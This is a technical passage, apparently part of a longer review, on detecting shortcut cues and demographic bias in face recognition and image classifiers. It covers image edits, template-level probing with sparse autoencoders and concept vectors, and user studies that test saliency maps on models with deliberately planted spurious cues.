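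A generator may also make larger mistakes for some groups than for others. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* used ChatGPT and Gemini to fill in the part of a face covered by a mask, then compared the result with a real photograph of the person. For both generators, the restored faces were less similar to the real ones for women than for men, and the scores also differed by race. An inspector who used such edits to compare groups could mistake a fault in the generator for a fault in the recognition model. Testing the same edit on several recognition models wouldn't rule this out, since they would all receive the same distorted faces.

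### Drawn-on beards and age checks

A study of age checks shows how much the results can depend on how the image is edited. The same design can be used to test identity recognition. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used simple graphics software to draw stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on photographs of children. Seven models estimated the children's ages, with a fixed cut-off of 13 years.

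The main measure is the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly judged to be under 13 before the edit but judged to be 13 or over afterwards. A repeat of the experiment used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2. The table gives flip rates averaged over all models and three datasets.

| Edit | Drawn overlay | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% |
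| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% |

Testing only the drawn moustache would have made it seem almost harmless. The researchers conclude that realistic alterations can make the models more vulnerable, but the generator may also have aged the skin around the mouth when it added the moustache. The drawn overlay looks less real but isolates the moustache better, because it changes only the pixels it covers. Neither version was compared with a neutral edit, such as a smudge of equal area on the forehead.

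Individual models differ widely, which the averages don't show. On one dataset, stubble flipped 61.0% of decisions by a model called MiVOLO and 21.0% of those by SigLIP2. Lipstick flipped 13.2% of MiVOLO's decisions and 39.5% of SigLIP2's. Results from another model are therefore a poor guide to how a developer's own model will behave.

A flip rate also counts changes in only one direction, from correct to wrong. On the same dataset, the drawn moustache flipped 0.6% of MiVOLO's correct decisions, but the share of children it classified correctly rose from 80.4% to 86.7%. The model evidently estimated lower ages for many children when the moustache was added. This improved accuracy on this test, but the drawn moustache still changed the decisions, so an inspector of any face model should count flips in both directions.

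The researchers then trained small classifiers on the models' internal features, adding edited children's faces to the training set. When the number of edited images was 1% of the number of underage samples, the best training method cut MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble to 3.7%, compared with about 34% for ordinary training. They used the same drawing software for the training and test images, so this doesn't show that the classifier would resist a beard drawn with a marker pen. Developers who train on their own edits need to keep different images, preferably real photographs, for the final test.

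### Cues nobody thought to edit

An experiment can rule out only the cues that someone chose to test. Although the Notre Dame researchers were studying hair, they attributed women's higher false match rate to face shape until they removed beards from the comparison. A beard and glasses together might also cause a false match that neither would cause alone, but testing combinations takes longer because ten suspected cues form 45 pairs.

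Saliency maps and clusters of errors can suggest what to edit next. Some features the model may be relying on, such as the general look of a particular camera, are hard to add to a photograph, so a developer may have to make the change in the template instead.

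## Looking inside the template for attributes and concepts

To change a trait in a template, a developer first has to find it among 512 unlabelled numbers. Methods for finding it range from small classifiers trained on labelled traits to dictionaries that split a template into thousands of candidate features.

### Reading traits with a classifier

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a neural network to classify 113 attributes, 40 labelled in CelebA and 73 in LFW. They used templates from ArcFace and from FaceNet, an older model whose templates have 128 numbers. Nobody in the test photographs appeared in the training photographs, so the network could not score well by memorizing the attributes of particular people.

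The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faces with the attribute and on faces without it, so guessing scores 50% even for a rare attribute. They also measured confidence by running the network 100 times with different random parts switched off and checking how well the answers agreed. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test images, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half with the highest confidence. Of the attributes tested, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were hard to predict.

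Many attributes that are easy to predict from a template are poor cues to identity. For ArcFace templates from CelebA, balanced accuracy was 94.0% for baldness, 92.8% for hats and 90.6% for glasses, but only 69.3% for a pointy nose and 60.7% for narrow eyes.

Part of this contrast comes from the labels. People agree on whether someone is wearing a hat, but not on whether a nose is pointy. Terhörst and colleagues discarded about half the LFW labels as ambiguous, and "pointy nose" was then in the group of attributes easiest to predict from FaceNet templates. Labels are also correlated. Hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a classifier that had learned only a person's sex could still predict lipstick well. Testing the lipstick classifier on women alone would show whether it had learned more than that.

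A classifier's failure to predict an attribute is even weaker evidence about what the template contains. Terhörst and colleagues point out that the pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or the training data too scarce. In their own tests, for example, the network predicted sex from ArcFace templates with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on the much smaller LFW.

Ren and colleagues (2024) instead reconstructed faces from templates. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as the models giving more weight to the jawline and facial proportions than to expression and head pose. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a classifier can detect a hat from a small part of the template while face shape takes up most of the rest.

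### How traits affect distances

Leroy and colleagues measured how far a trait affects the distance between templates of different people, which is closer to what decides a match. They used 1,965 people from CelebA, with one photograph per person for this analysis. For each trait, they compared the distances between people who share it with the distances between people who differ in it. Their measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

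KS = largest value of | F_same(d) − F_diff(d) | over all distances *d*

Here F_same(d) is the share of same-trait pairs no further apart than *d*, and F_diff(d) is the corresponding share of pairs that differ in the trait. If 30% of pairs in which both people wear glasses lie within a distance of 0.95, compared with 18% of mixed pairs, the gap at that distance is 0.12. A KS of 0 means the trait has no effect on distances, and a KS of 1 means the two sets of distances don't overlap.

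Most of the 40 traits had a statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence. A thousand people form almost half a million pairs, enough to make a tiny difference significant, and pairs that share a person aren't independent. The size of KS is more informative. It was well below 1 for every trait, and larger for traits that stayed the same across a person's photographs. To measure how much a trait varies, Leroy and colleagues used entropy:

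H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where *p* is the share of a person's photographs that show the trait. A man who is bald in every picture has an entropy of 0 for baldness, and a woman who smiles in half of hers has an entropy of 1 for smiling. Across five models, the rank correlation between entropy and KS ran from −0.57 to −0.66.

The models organise people mainly by stable traits, but these traits are only known to be stable within CelebA. An actor who wore the same beard in all his CelebA pictures also has an entropy of 0 for beards, so a model that had learned his beard as a shortcut would produce the same correlation. It would be better to calculate the entropy from photographs taken ten years apart.

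The second measure concerns images of one person. Leroy and colleagues used an image generator to vary head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression, one at a time. For each image *x* they found the direction *v*(x) in which the template moves when the trait increases slightly, and scaled it to length 1. They then calculated

invariance energy = average of [ 1 − v(x) · v(x′) ] over nearby templates of the same person

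The energy is 0 if every template moves in the same direction and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Leroy and colleagues take a high value to mean that the model has learned to ignore the trait. Of the traits they tested, head angle and age had the lowest energy, and lighting had one of the highest. When they trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on synthetic faces that varied in only one trait, the energy for that trait rose most.

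Scaling each direction to length 1 lets developers compare a change of hair colour with a turn of the head, but it discards how far the template moved. A trait that shifts every template by 0.01 in the same direction has an energy of 0, while one that shifts them by 0.3 in scattered directions has an energy near 1 and would cause far more rejections. Developers should therefore report the change in similarity score alongside the energy.

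### Groups that nobody labelled

These methods need a list of traits to begin with. Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, searches for groups without one. The method, LatentAlign, starts from a few similar templates and averages them, giving each person equal weight however many photographs they have:

v = Σ w_j e_j / | Σ w_j e_j |, with w_j = 1 / (number of images of that person in the group)

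It then adds to the group whichever remaining template is most closely aligned with *v*, recalculates *v*, and repeats until no remaining template is aligned closely enough. As the group grows, features specific to individual people tend to cancel out, leaving the features they share.

Serna describes four groups found in a dataset built to measure racial bias. The table gives ArcFace's false match rate within each group, at a threshold where the rate across the whole dataset is 0.1%. It also gives the rate for the nearest group that attribute labels could form.

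| Group | Formed from labels | Found by LatentAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Indian men with turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 14.5% | 31.8% |

The selection method itself partly causes the higher rates in the last column. If the members of a group have an average alignment of *m* with their common direction, their average similarity to one another is about *m*². An alignment of 0.6 implies an average score of about 0.36 between strangers, so a method that collects aligned templates will collect people whom the model confuses. Identity errors in the dataset would raise the rates further, because two photographs of one person under different names would count as a false match.

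The descriptions are more useful than the rates because they pointed to black-and-white photographs, which no label in the dataset covered and few developers would have thought to test. A developer could convert colour photographs of other people to greyscale and check whether false matches rise. Serna acknowledges that the method only uses existing photographs and can't separate the effect of a trait from the effects of lighting, pose or resolution.

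### Directions for chosen concepts

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018 to test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept that a person has chosen. The developer collects images that show the concept, say glasses, and random images for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets, and the vector *v* at right angles to its boundary points towards glasses. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept, for image *x*, is

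S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations and h_k for the rest of the network, which turns them into the output for class *k*. The usual summary, called TCAV, is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

A face comparison has no class, but a developer can replace h_k with the similarity score. For two templates *a* and *b* of length 1, the rate of change as *a* moves along *v* is

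S(a, b) = b · v − (a · b)(a · v)

Suppose two strangers score 0.30. The first wears no glasses (a · v = −0.05) and the second does (b · v = 0.20). Then *S* is 0.20 + 0.015 = 0.215, and moving the first template by 0.1 towards glasses raises the score by about 0.02. The size of this increase matters, but TCAV ignores it, so a concept that raises every score by 0.0001 gets the same TCAV value as one that raises every score by 0.1.

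CAVs also require someone to choose the concept and find images of it. Automatic methods extract concepts from the activations instead, often by non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates a table *A* of activations, with one row per image, as UWᵀ, where the columns of *W* are the concepts and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each image. *U* and *W* can't have negative entries, so concepts can be added together but not subtracted.

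Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, show that an approximation can be close to the activations and still change the classifier's decisions. On photographs of trains that the original network had all classified correctly, an earlier method called CRAFT produced approximations that the network got right only 40% of the time. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changed predictions:

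minimise ½ |A − UWᵀ|² + λ × KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities from the approximation differ from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The absolute differences in class probability add up to at most √(2 × KL). On CelebA, with a 34-layer network, FACE's average divergence of 0.021 limits this sum to 0.20 on average, compared with a limit of 0.47 for CRAFT.

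That network sorted CelebA faces into black hair, blond hair, gray hair and hats. For gray hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, another method's was the forehead, and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relied on facial features, which is plausible because gray hair goes with age and a classifier could learn wrinkles instead. But their evidence is a set of example patches. When they deleted each method's top concepts from the activations, FACE scored 0.635 and CRAFT 0.604, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for CRAFT, so the test barely separates the two methods on this dataset. Recolouring the hair in the photographs would settle more directly whether the network relies on hair or facial features.

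FACE needs changes before it can work on a face matcher. Templates contain negative numbers, so the factorisation would have to use an earlier layer whose outputs are never negative. A matcher also has no class probabilities, so the penalty could instead measure changes in the template's scores against a fixed set of other templates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each template as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

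x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each dictionary entry d_n is a list of 512 numbers, like a template, and *c* is a constant. A small network, the encoder, calculates the amounts z_n from the template. These amounts differ between photographs, and nearly all are zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make x̂ as close as possible to the template *x*.

Without the limit on how many entries can be active, the dictionary could consist of arbitrary mixtures. When the autoencoder can use only 32 entries per template, it can reconstruct templates more accurately if its entries represent patterns that recur in some faces and are absent from most. One entry might be active mainly for faces with thick glasses, even though training includes no label for glasses. However, an entry may not have a meaning people can name.

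The original design penalised the total of all the amounts, which kept most of them at zero but also made the remaining ones too small. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by keeping the *k* largest amounts and setting the rest to zero.

*Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied another variant to faces. In *FaceMINT* (2025), Rot, Jutreša and colleagues turned this line of work into a software library and tested several variants on two models, AdaFace and SwinFace. Each dictionary has 65,536 entries, too many to inspect by hand, so they sampled 200 from each. For each sampled entry, two examiners separately looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly. The entry counted as interpretable if the examiners agreed on what the photographs had in common.

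The sample came from entries active for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs. Rot and colleagues chose this range because the examiners could find patterns in it, but the range leaves out common traits. If 5% of the photographs show glasses, an entry for glasses in general would be active too often to fall within it. An inspector looking for shortcuts would want to include such entries.

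Rot and colleagues also designed a test of the labels. For an entry labelled "thick glasses", they edit the glasses out of a photograph and check that the entry's activation drops to zero while the other entries stay much the same. They also require the cosine similarity between the old and new templates to stay high. An inspector would instead treat that similarity as a result, because it measures how much the glasses mattered to the template. If the activation drops to zero and the similarity stays high, the label is right but the model makes little use of the glasses.

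### SCOUT: from a phrase to a template edit

Several of the same researchers have since automated the naming. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) starts from a phrase such as "bald" and searches for a matching dictionary entry in a four-stage procedure.

In the first, they train a sparse autoencoder for each of four recognition models on Glint360K, a set of about 17 million photographs. Each autoencoder has 8,192 entries, of which 32 are active on average.

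In the second, CLIP, a general model that compares images with text, scores the photographs against short descriptions. For baldness, the positive descriptions are "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and the negative ones are "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting". The 1,024 highest-scoring photographs form the positive set and the 1,024 lowest-scoring form the negative set. For each entry *n* and concept *c*, the selectivity is

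S_n(c) = r_n⁺(c) − r_n⁻(c)

where r_n⁺ is the share of positive photographs in which the entry is active and r_n⁻ is the same share for the negative ones. An entry active in 820 of the bald photographs and 20 of the others would have a selectivity of 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. The ten most selective entries then go through a second check. Of the 10,000 photographs that activate an entry most strongly, with duplicates of the same person removed, CLIP must classify at least 80% as bald.

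Neither check rules out that an entry responds to a trait related to baldness rather than to baldness itself. Most people in a set of bald faces are probably older men, and few people in a set with thick, parted hair are. An entry that responds to older men could therefore score well on selectivity, and many of the faces that activate it would also be bald. Drawing the negative set from men of similar age who have hair would make the test stricter.

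The third stage turns templates back into pictures so a person can see what an entry does. Todorov and colleagues use one decoder for all four models and a second, separately trained one for ArcFace. If both decoders show the same change, it is less likely to be an artifact of one decoder.

The fourth stage is the intervention. Todorov and colleagues add the chosen entry, scaled to length 1, to a template and restore the template's length:

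x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|

If *d* is at right angles to *x*, the cosine between the old and new templates is 1/√(1 + α²), which is 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1. The researchers decoded 100 edited templates and scored the pictures again with CLIP, using different descriptions from those used to find the entry. At α = 0.4, the baldness score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the recognition model. Changing the descriptions guards against an entry that fits only one wording, but CLIP is still used both to find the entry and to score the edited pictures. If it scores very short fair hair as baldness, that error will affect both steps.

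### How much the identity test shows

Todorov and colleagues tested whether such edits disturb matching. They took pairs from LFW, edited one template in each pair at the full α = 1, and repeated this for every entry in the dictionary. They fixed the threshold at the value that gave a false match rate of 1 in 100 on unedited pairs. The table shows false non-match rates.

| Model | Unedited | Average entry | Worst entry |
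|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, 50-layer | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Swin transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace, 100-layer | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The largest increase is 0.50 percentage points, and Todorov and colleagues conclude that matching remains essentially unchanged. The edit was strong. If the reconstruction consists of 32 active entries of equal size, roughly at right angles to each other, each normally contributes about 0.14, so α = 1 is around seven times the usual amount.

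But the threshold was lenient. At α = 1, an entry unrelated to either face multiplies the score by about 0.71, so a mated pair that scored 0.45 drops to 0.32. On the curve of non-mated scores fitted in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, a false match rate of 1 in 100 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.23, and 1 in 10,000 to about 0.34, so the pair would still match at the first threshold but not at the second. LFW also contains few mated pairs that score this low, so the bearded and clean-shaven pairs in Hadrian would have been a harder test.

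The study doesn't report the false match rate after editing, although false matches are the more worrying error for many shared traits. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020) reports that glasses make people look more alike because they cover an important part of the face. A template edit could have a similar effect. Suppose two strangers score 0.15, and the second template has a component of 0.30 along the entry for glasses. Adding that entry to the first template at α = 1 raises the score to about (0.15 + 0.30)/1.41 = 0.32, which is above the threshold of 0.23 and therefore a false match.

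The dictionary also fails to capture much of the template. The reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, depending on the model, which leaves roughly 31% to 41% of the template's squared length unexplained. The search would miss a shortcut encoded in that part. FaceMINT's larger dictionaries reach a cosine of almost 1, but they barely simplify the template because they use 200 or 400 active entries to describe 512 numbers.

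The dictionary may also split a trait across several entries, such as separate ones for stubble, grey beards and moustaches. Changing them one at a time could have little effect even if the model relies heavily on facial hair. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that no single entry can break many easy matches at a lenient threshold. It doesn't establish that the models don't use beards, glasses or baldness. The result is still useful to someone who wants to edit templates without losing the person's identity.

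### Removing a direction and recounting the errors

A developer who suspects that a readable trait affects decisions can measure its contribution exactly, because the cosine score is a simple sum. For two templates of length 1 and a direction *v* of length 1,

a · b = (a · v)(b · v) + contribution of everything at right angles to v

If the templates of two bearded strangers have a similarity score of 0.36, and each has a component of 0.25 along the beard direction, that direction contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the score. Removing it from both templates and rescaling them to length 1 gives a new score of (0.36 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625) = 0.317. With a match threshold of 0.34, the pair no longer falsely matches. The developer can repeat this for every false match in a test set and count how many depend on the beard direction.

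As with image edits, the count needs a control, such as removing other directions along which templates vary about as much. Developers should also remove the direction from the templates of mated pairs, because a direction that causes false matches may also contribute to correct ones.

Removing one direction may leave part of the trait behind. To check, the developer trains a new attribute classifier on the altered templates. If it still detects beards, the developer can remove the direction it found and repeat until no classifier beats chance. Each step also removes some information about identity, so a rise in recognition errors after ten steps is weaker evidence that the model relies on beards than a rise after one.

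Correlated traits are a harder problem, because a direction found by comparing bearded with clean-shaven people also points towards being male. Serna's direction for blonde white women has this problem. When Serna moved templates along it and decoded them, attribute scores for blond hair, youth, femininity and white skin all tended to rise together. Photographs of the same people with and without the trait give a cleaner direction:

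v = average of (template with beard − template without beard)

Each difference comes from one man, so sex and face shape largely cancel out. A developer should estimate the direction on some men, test it on others, and check that moving along it does not change the age or sex that attribute classifiers predict. People should check any software-generated labels separately for each group the system will serve.

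Editing a template along such a direction can also help separate the effect of a beard from that of the jaw it hides. Adding the average beard direction to a man's clean-shaven template leaves most of the template's information about his jaw in place. If the score falls nearly as far as it does with a real photograph of him bearded, the model probably uses the beard itself to identify him. If it falls much less, the hidden jaw is the more likely cause, or the direction captures only part of how the model encodes beards. Templates from real photographs of other bearded men help distinguish these explanations by showing how far a beard normally moves a template along the direction. A larger step may create a template that no photograph of a face would produce.

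## Experiments with planted faults and human judges

It is hard to check whether inspectors who use maps, image edits and template directions correctly judge if a model is sound, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Some researchers therefore plant a fault by training a model on data in which a cue they chose correlates with the right answer. They then give explanations of the model's decisions to people or to a program and count how often the cue is found.

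### Planting a fault and checking that it took

A model may ignore the planted cue, and then there is no fault for an inspector to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, guard against this with a spurious score. They take images that lack the cue and that the model puts in some other class, add the cue, and calculate

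spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class

In the experiment, a model counts as faulty if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and class.

With a face recognition model, a developer could count false matches instead. The developer would paste a small mark into every training photograph of certain people and, after training, add the same mark to both images in pairs showing different people. If the false match rate at a fixed threshold then rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the model would have learned the mark.

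The experiment also needs models without the fault, because an inspector who rejects every model would catch every planted fault. In a hypothetical example, inspectors reject 15 of 20 faulty models and 8 of 20 clean ones. They catch 75% of the faulty models, but if only one model in five has such a fault in practice, about 32% of the models they reject will be faulty.

Such an experiment measures how well the inspection works. The model that a company plans to release may have faults of quite another kind.

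### Forty people compare maps of face recognition models

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair face recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They also trained two biased models, one on a set that showed light-skinned faces only in frontal pose and the other on a set that showed dark-skinned faces only in frontal pose. Forty people then each made 32 comparisons of maps from the models in an online study. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the pixels.

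Participants favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time when the dark-skinned faces had been frontal only, which is close to chance (p = .36). They chose the biased model 58.1% of the time when the light-skinned faces had been frontal only (p = .005). Their confidence did not vary systematically with the models' fairness either, so a company could not fix the method by keeping only the confident answers.

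The p-values are consistent with roughly 300 choices for each of these two pairings. If those choices were independent, a 95% interval around 52.8% would run from about 47% to 58%, so even at the top of the range people would pick the wrong model about two times in five. The preference for the biased model is less certain than p = .005 implies, because a binomial test treats every choice as independent. These choices came from 40 people, and a few who liked a particular style of map could have repeated that preference across many trials.

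The fault was also hard to see in a map. A model whose training images show light-skinned faces only from the front may compare eyes and noses normally in a frontal photograph, then fail when the head is turned. The cause is a lack of turned heads in the training images, which doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph. A developer who suspected this fault would do better to test the model on turned heads and count the rejections for each skin tone.

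Rodrigues and colleagues limit their conclusion to pixel-level maps alone and to non-expert users. Participants judged the models from maps, whereas a developer would normally have error counts and could edit the photographs. Lay people may also have little idea of what a sound map looks like. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who proposes to publish maps so that the public can judge a system's fairness.

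### Why people reject a model

An older experiment suggests that people pay more attention to a model's answers than to its attribution maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers. For one fault, they pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The classifier was then 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

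The researchers made maps of this classifier with 15 methods and compared them with two ideal maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The first ideal map marked the whole background and nothing else. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second ideal map gave the background the pattern that the method being tested produced for an empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. A method called VarGrad scored 0.075 against the first map and 0.98 against the second, so whether it counts as having detected the fault depends on the choice of ideal map. The results as a whole still support the researchers' conclusion that the maps picked up the background.

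They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and the maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
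| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the testers rated the background model no lower than the sound one, but with the other two methods they rated it lower. Most testers in every group said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model.

The judges rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breed. The maps would have helped them little, because when Adebayo and colleagues trained one classifier with an image's correct label and another with the wrong one, the two maps of that image had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method.

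Relying on predictions is risky in face recognition because a model that uses a shortcut may give few wrong answers before release. A tester who judged Wu and colleagues' fifteen models by their answers on LFW would have approved them all. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know dogs, and might behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

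### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

A developer who suspects that a model relies on glasses can collect pairs with glasses and look at their maps, but one with no suspicion has to notice the glasses among everything else in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues tested these two situations separately in their 2022 experiments.

The researchers planted three cues in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. The next table shows results for the tag in the classifier that estimates bone age from hand X-rays. It uses the same similarity measure as the bird and dog experiment. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

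| What was compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

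The top row shows that the maps mark the tag when the model relies on it. The values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also mark the tag when the model ignores it. In the dog task, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A tag has sharp, high-contrast edges that may attract colour in any map, and glasses frames have similar edges. An inspector who sees red frames should therefore check how red they are in the map of a model known not to use them.

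The bottom row represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. For three methods, the faulty and normal models gave quite different maps, but this doesn't help the inspector much because no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image, and an inspector rarely has a normal version of the model for comparison. Even two normal models trained from different random starts would give somewhat different maps.

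None of the map methods revealed blur. Concept activation vectors revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and produced no false alarms. They detected blur poorly even when the researchers tested for it. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the method could not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one.

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told some participants about the possible cues and left the others uninformed. As in the earlier study, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. These are the medians:

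| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that nobody clearly rejected the faulty model without being told of the cue, and that among informed participants only those with concept scores did. The evidence for the concept scores is thin, however. Informed participants with concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the normal model (2 versus 3), but so did those with SmoothGrad maps (3 versus 4). Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point higher. With medians this coarse, a one-point difference could easily be noise.

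The finding about uninformed participants is more reliable because it holds for every type of explanation. These participants rated the faulty model 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so the explanations did make them doubt the model but didn't give them a reason to reject it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation can expose a cue that nobody knew about in advance. It is more hopeful, arguing that some types may be effective. Even then, a person could overlook evidence in an explanation that a measure detects.

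Choosing a better saliency map may not help people much. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcome, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect. Benefits were more common in tasks focused on the AI than in tasks focused on the images. This is mildly encouraging for inspectors, because their task is to judge the AI.

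Experts could do better than the people in these experiments, because forensic face examiners know which facial features change little over time and developers know how networks tend to fail. Rodrigues and colleagues studied lay people, and the participants with machine learning experience in the 2022 study judged a dog classifier, so neither study shows how an examiner or an experienced developer would interpret maps from a face recognition model.

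### The horse and the copyright tag

Researchers have nevertheless used maps to find shortcuts that nobody planted. In the classic case, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

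The copyright tag was an easy cue to find because it lay in a corner, away from the horse, so colour on the tag in a map could not be mistaken for colour on the horse's head or legs. Recognising that the tag was not part of the horse took no special knowledge. Anyone who doubted the map could cover the tag and run the classifier again.

An aligned face crop has few corners where an irrelevant cue can sit apart from the face, and beards and glasses overlap features that a model should compare. Lipstick is about the closest equivalent to the copyright tag, and it was one of the cues that Sarridis and colleagues recovered best from averaged maps. But a map that highlights the mouth can't show whether the model used the lipstick or the lips.

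A tag is also easy to overlook if few photographs have one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model's maps may look sound simply because the images lack the cue. If 2% of the test images contain it, an inspector has to look at 149 maps for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95), and may still not notice it.

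### Watermarks, hair colour and clustered maps

Delzer and Bender planted cues in two tasks that used face photographs from CelebA. In one, a classifier had to tell whether a person was smiling, and every photograph had a watermark in the lower right corner, usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. In the other, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and the planted cue was the person's gender.

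Each task had two versions, each with a total of 1,000 images for training and validation. In the stricter version, the cue matched the answer in 98% of the images. Of the 20 exceptions, 16 were in the training set and 4 in the validation set.

Ordinary validation almost completely failed to reveal the problem. In the stricter version of the smile task, the classifier scored 94.0% on validation images, where the watermark was as informative as in training. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of smile and watermark, it scored 51.3% overall and 7.3% on the worst combination. The hair classifier scored 92.0% in validation but averaged 72.7% across the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Delzer and Bender suggest that gender is harder to exploit than the watermark because a network has to infer it from many smaller features.

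Individual maps from the smile task showed the watermark clearly. Some showed that the classifier treated a bold watermark as evidence of a smile and ignored the mouth. The researchers had difficulty when they tried to sort all the images by clustering their maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done. In the stricter smile task, the clusters marked 42 images as exceptions to the usual pattern, but only 13 of these were among the 20 actual exceptions. For the other smile task and both hair tasks, the researchers obtained no usable clusters.

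These results also took a lot of work and prior knowledge. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many network layers and settings, plotted the maps, and outlined clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, so by the standard of the 2022 experiments they were confirming a suspicion. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have repeated their successes.

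They had expected the watermark to be easier because clustering had worked well on watermarks before. One likely reason for the difference is that their watermark appeared in every photograph and varied only in strength, whereas the tag on the horse pictures was either present or absent. Twenty exceptions may also have been too few to form a pattern. Face recognition has both problems, since beards vary in length and shared cues may affect only a small fraction of pairs.

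In the hair task, the maps often clustered by background colour instead of by gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample, but they had no background labels to check this. This counts as a failure in the experiment because the clusters missed the planted cue, but the method may have found a second shortcut that nobody had planted. An inspector who found such a cluster could replace the backgrounds and see whether the predictions changed.

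### Repairing the models

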